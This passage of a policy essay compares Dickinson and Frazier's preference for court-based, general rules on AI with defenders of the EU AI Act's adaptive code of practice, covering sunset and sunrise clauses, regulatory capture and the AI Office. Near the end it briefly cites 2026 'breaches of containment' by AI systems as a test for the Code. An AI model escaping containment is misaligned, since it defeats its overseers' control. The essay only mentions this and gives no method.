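In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) apply the argument to AI and give compute thresholds as an example of a rule that will soon be outdated. By contrast, if a chatbot makes a false and damaging claim about a dentist, a court can ask whether the company was at fault without determining how much compute was used to train the chatbot.

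Much of the history of AI legislation supports them. General rules contain fewer technical details that can become outdated, and the layers of guidance on the AI Act resemble the informal rule-making that worries Dickinson.

But judges also need to understand the technology. For example, a Munich court ruling on song lyrics and a London court ruling on photographs both had to decide what a model contains. A judge's technical mistake can also last a long time, because later courts may follow it.

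Lawsuits also depend on people knowing that software has harmed them, and rejected job applicants seldom know this. Compensation is a poor remedy for a catastrophe because the company might be unable to pay. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks may need narrow, temporary statutes, so they disagree with supporters of AI legislation partly about how often such cases arise.

For those cases they propose three safeguards. A *sunset clause* makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, a *sunrise clause* delays it until an agency is ready to enforce it, and a *retrospective review* checks whether it worked. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus included something like a sunrise clause, which tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. One advantage of fixed dates is that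 companies on a standards committee can't postpone their own duties by working slowly.

### The reply from defenders of adaptive regulation

Defenders of the AI Act reply that legislators can keep a law current without leaving the subject to the courts. Uuk points out that legislators deliberately left details out of the Act and had the AI Office organise a code of practice, which can change "without reopening the law". They also set up bodies to monitor the technology and advise on it. Uuk accepts that critics may reasonably ask whether the Act relies too heavily on a voluntary code.

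The AI Office and the Scientific Panel are a good answer to the objection that every technical rule must become outdated. The AI Office can ask 30 companies the same question in one week, while courts learn from whatever disputes people bring. The Scientific Panel can recommend action before anyone has been harmed.

Easy revision is a weaker answer to the concern about capture, because companies can also lobby officials to weaken the code. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will do the patient work of reviewing rules, and the panel's late appointment partly supports that view. The breaches of containment in 2026 offer a practical test. If the companies' answers reveal a gap in the Code, the AI Office can have the Code revised in months, and outsiders will be able to compare the new wording with the old.
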